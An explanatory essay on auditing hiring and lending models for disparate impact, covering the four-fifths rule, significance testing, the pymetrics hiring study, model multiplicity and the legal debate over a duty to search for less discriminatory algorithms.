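California officials introduced the rule in 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official explanation for the figure. According to one account, some officials wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a rule that enforcement staff could apply without running statistical tests.

Federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. At the time, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. In their questions and answers, the agencies describe the rule as a practical way to direct attention to serious discrepancies, and say it is "not intended as a legal definition".

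Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and one federal court held that an employer couldn't defeat a claim just by satisfying the rule. Yet popular software for checking models calculates the same ratio and labels it "disparate impact", as though it were the legal conclusion. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object that the rule flags some practices that don't need scrutiny and misses others that do. They also warn that developers can game the rule if they build a model to meet it. An employer could game it by accepting members of group B at random.

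### Small samples and many comparisons

If an employer decides on 20 applicants, 10 from each of two groups, by tossing a fair coin for each, one group's acceptance rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's 56% of the time. With large numbers, the four-fifths rule can be too lenient. If an employer accepts 58% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.86, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

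Auditors therefore add a significance test. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, they calculate

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The result is the gap in standard deviations, the unit the Supreme Court used in *Hazelwood*. If the coin selects seven people from one group and four from the other, the ratio is 0.57 but *z* is only 1.3, well short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. In the larger example, *z* is about 11.

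A cut-off of 1.96 gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests on fair models, so an auditor who tests 1,000 fair models will find about 50 significant gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the significant results are false alarms.

Comparing several groups at once creates a similar problem, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentFairBench* that the gap is about 2.25 times as large on average. They were testing whether AI agents treat people differently when their names suggest a different race or sex. In an early draft, they had compared the spread across six groups with the random difference between two runs and taken the ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity, although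 a fair model would have scored about 2.25. The four-fifths rule is open to the same mistake, since it compares each group with whichever one happens to have the highest rate.

### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually good data for an audit, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

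Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

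| Group | Recommended overall | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Black applicants sent about 40,000 applications, 26% of their total, to positions that still showed adverse impact on them after the correction. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded at this stage. The average shortfall was about 29 percentage points.

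These gaps didn't show in the overall figures because those figures also included many positions where the groups fared about equally. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If one model recommends 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and another does the reverse for a different job, both groups have a combined rate of 65% when each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs. At Berkeley, by contrast, most of an apparent gap disappeared in the figures for individual departments. In both cases the smaller unit is more informative because that is where someone made the decision. The federal guidelines also call for assessing each job separately, and a vendor's fair average across 156 employers doesn't help a person turned down for one job.

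These results are less certain because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, since they could count only applicants who stated their race and had to leave out positions with too few of them. But missing answers can also distort the ratio for a position. Suppose 100 Black people apply for a job and 40 state their race, of whom the model recommends 16. If it also recommends 36 of the other 60, its true rate for Black applicants is 52%, not the 40% calculated from those who stated their race. If the White rate is 60%, the ratio is 0.87 instead of 0.67. The data also cover many countries. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so the study applies an American standard to many jobs that American law may not cover.

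The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were unrelated. The researchers attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor, partly because they found no such pattern in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that didn't share a vendor would often reject the same people.

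### Do the games measure anything useful?

The disparities don't establish whether the employers broke the law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict job performance. An employer might be able to justify a large gap if they predict it well, but would otherwise be turning people away for no good reason.

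For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of an employer's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model therefore predicts whether someone resembles the existing staff, which isn't the same as whether they would do the job well. If the employer had previously turned away good Black candidates, the model could learn to prefer traits common among the people hired instead.

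The gaps also appeared despite the company's efforts to prevent them. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had trained them to avoid adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because the applicants differed from the people whose data the company used for its checks. An auditor should therefore examine results for real applicants as well as the developer's tests.

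### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Many different models can be equally accurate at the same task, which is known as *model multiplicity*. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, use this to dispute a defense that a firm may offer, that accurate prediction requires the gap when base rates differ. Unless a model already predicts as well as possible, another model can usually make no more mistakes but make them about different people.

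Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. The lender builds two models that each make 40 mistakes across the 200 applicants, so both are 80% accurate.

| | First model, group A | First model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good payers refused | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Defaulters approved | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
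| Total approved | 70 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Approval rates differ between the groups by 30 points under the first model and by 10 under the second. If the second model is available, differing base rates didn't force the lender to accept a 30-point gap. This answers part of the base-rate defence even if the groups do differ. It doesn't show that the lender knew about the second model or chose the first because of race.

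Equally accurate models can still differ widely in whom they approve. A third model could also make 40 mistakes by refusing 20 good payers from group A and approving 20 defaulters from group B. It would approve 40 people from group A and 70 from group B, reversing the original gap. Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, although refusing a good payer and approving a defaulter rarely cost a lender the same amount. An auditor comparing models should therefore use the measure that matters to the business and check which people each model gets wrong.

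### Should firms have to search?

In an American disparate impact case, the worker or borrower must normally identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that firms should have to search for one before they use a model that creates a disparity. A firm already tries different predictors, settings and ways of handling missing data to find the most accurate model. It could compare the gaps between groups at the same time, whereas an outsider usually lacks the data, money and expertise. They add that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap.

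Black and colleagues find some support for this duty in older law. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described proving an alternative as the worker's task, but the 1978 Guidelines still called for employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives when they validated a test. The obstacle is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires the worker to demonstrate an alternative. Black and colleagues reply that Congress tied this step to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, which had not ruled out considering alternatives when deciding whether an employer had justified its practice.

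The Guidelines may soon offer less support. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed them from its hiring rules, though it still requires that tests relate to the job. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the EEOC plans to withdraw them, which would take away the accepted method of proving that a test is valid. A separate EEOC proposal would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, no one could measure the gaps that firms are supposed to reduce.

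One practical objection to a duty to search is cost. Black and colleagues think many useful changes are easy for developers to make, but accept that some searches would cost more than a firm could afford. They also accept that a search may fail, because a model that already makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. They point to the online lender Upstart, whose independent monitor found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance after a fairly limited search.

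A smaller gap may also not last. Suppose a lender tries 1,000 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and chance shifts each measured gap by about 2 points in either direction. If those errors are unrelated, the smallest measured gap will be about 3.5 points, but that model's gap will return to about 10 when the lender uses it on new applicants. The lender can guard against this by choosing a model using one set of applicants and then measuring its gap and accuracy on another.

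The most serious legal objection is to using race or sex to choose between models. Neither of the lender's two models needs group membership as an input, but the lender must know applicants' groups to compare the models' gaps. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms the group that is "balanced down". In the example, the lender would refuse five more good payers from group A if it switched to the second model.

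One reply is that nobody is entitled to the first model's particular mistakes, and that the second model applies the same rule to everyone. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before it has assessed anyone looks more like designing a test than throwing out a test's results, as New Haven did. The reply is weaker if a firm replaces a model because it dislikes the racial make-up of the people the model has just selected. Courts have not settled how broadly the Office's argument applies.

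### Showing that a better model exists

Someone challenging a large AI system can rarely afford to build a comparable one, and the system's owner will probably treat the model and its data as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show, without building a model of the same size, that a less discriminatory one exists.

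Each possible model can be shown as a point on a chart, with the gap in selection rates along the bottom and prediction error up the side. Each size of gap has a lowest achievable error, and the line joining those points is called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can't have a smaller gap without making worse predictions. If the model in dispute lies well above the frontier, its owner could have chosen one with a smaller gap, less error or both.

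Finding the frontier for large models normally means training many of them. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the frontier changes with model size and the amount of training data. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, use them to fit the formula, and calculate the frontier for a model as large as the disputed one. They would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data the developer used to train it. A court might be more willing to order a company to provide these than to provide the model itself.

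The method is not yet ready for use in court. The researchers tested it on synthetic data, where it worked even when some of the formula's assumptions were false, but real applications might break those assumptions in other ways. It also covers only one measure of error and one measure of disparity. A judge might not accept a point on a chart as an alternative that an employer had refused to adopt.

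### What lenders do

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Firms commonly start by reviewing each predictor and removing any that are too closely tied to a protected characteristic. They then check the riskiest models for gaps in results between groups. Except in mortgage lending, they usually don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

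When a model fails, most firms remove one predictor at a time and retrain the model to see if the gap shrinks. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models, which is unsurprising because the remaining predictors often contain much of the same information. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

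Firms disagree about how much accuracy they should give up. Some modellers reject any loss, and one participant described colleagues who treated a change of 0.000001 in a model's AUC as meaningful. Others pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it. If a firm tolerates that loss for its own convenience, it is hard to see why a smaller loss would make an alternative unworkable. The law doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable. Black and colleagues read earlier cases as allowing an alternative that is slightly less effective or costs somewhat more, while the Office of Legal Counsel insists on equal effectiveness.

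People often use base rates to justify a gap. One lawyer's firm compares a model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate, and treats the model as low risk if they match. This is a reasonable way to detect a model that exaggerates the difference between groups. But the lender that gave everyone their neighbourhood's average would also pass, because the check doesn't test whether a better model was available.

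Many firms also withhold customers' race and sex from the people who build the models, to avoid accusations of disparate treatment. At some firms, the testing team can tell the builders to change a model but can't say what was wrong with it. One firm lets builders run an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can do so, in case they use repeated runs to work out people's race.

Participants said they did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly, not because they feared lawsuits. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rule, so some firms may have cut back since then. The sample left out small lenders, and participants may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

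### From a gap to a finding

An auditor who starts with a gap would need the following evidence, roughly in this order:

1. *Complete records for one decision.* These should cover everyone the model assessed for a particular job or type of loan, including their group and result. If many people's group is unknown, the auditor should check whether their results differ from everyone else's.
2. *A gap that chance is unlikely to explain.* The auditor should report the selection rates and the number of people as well as the ratio, and correct for the number of comparisons.
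3. *A link between the model and the gap.* Recruiters may have overruled the model, or an earlier step may have removed most of one group. Running the model again on the same applicants can separate its effect from theirs.
4. *The rule the model applied, and why its designers chose it.* The auditor should look for group membership, close substitutes for it and different thresholds, or estimate the thresholds from outcomes if the firm won't reveal them. Proof that the firm treated people worse because of their group can establish disparate treatment whether or not the model is accurate.
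5. *Evidence that the score predicts something the firm legitimately needs.* This requires a trustworthy label, outcomes for some of the people the model would reject, and a check of accuracy in each group. If the score predicts nothing useful, the firm will struggle to justify the gap.
6. *A search for alternatives, confirmed on new applicants.* If a comparable model has a smaller gap and the firm refuses to use it, the auditor has strong evidence of unlawful disparate impact in places where the law recognises such claims. If a thorough search finds nothing better, the firm has a much stronger case that it couldn't have made equally good decisions with a smaller gap.
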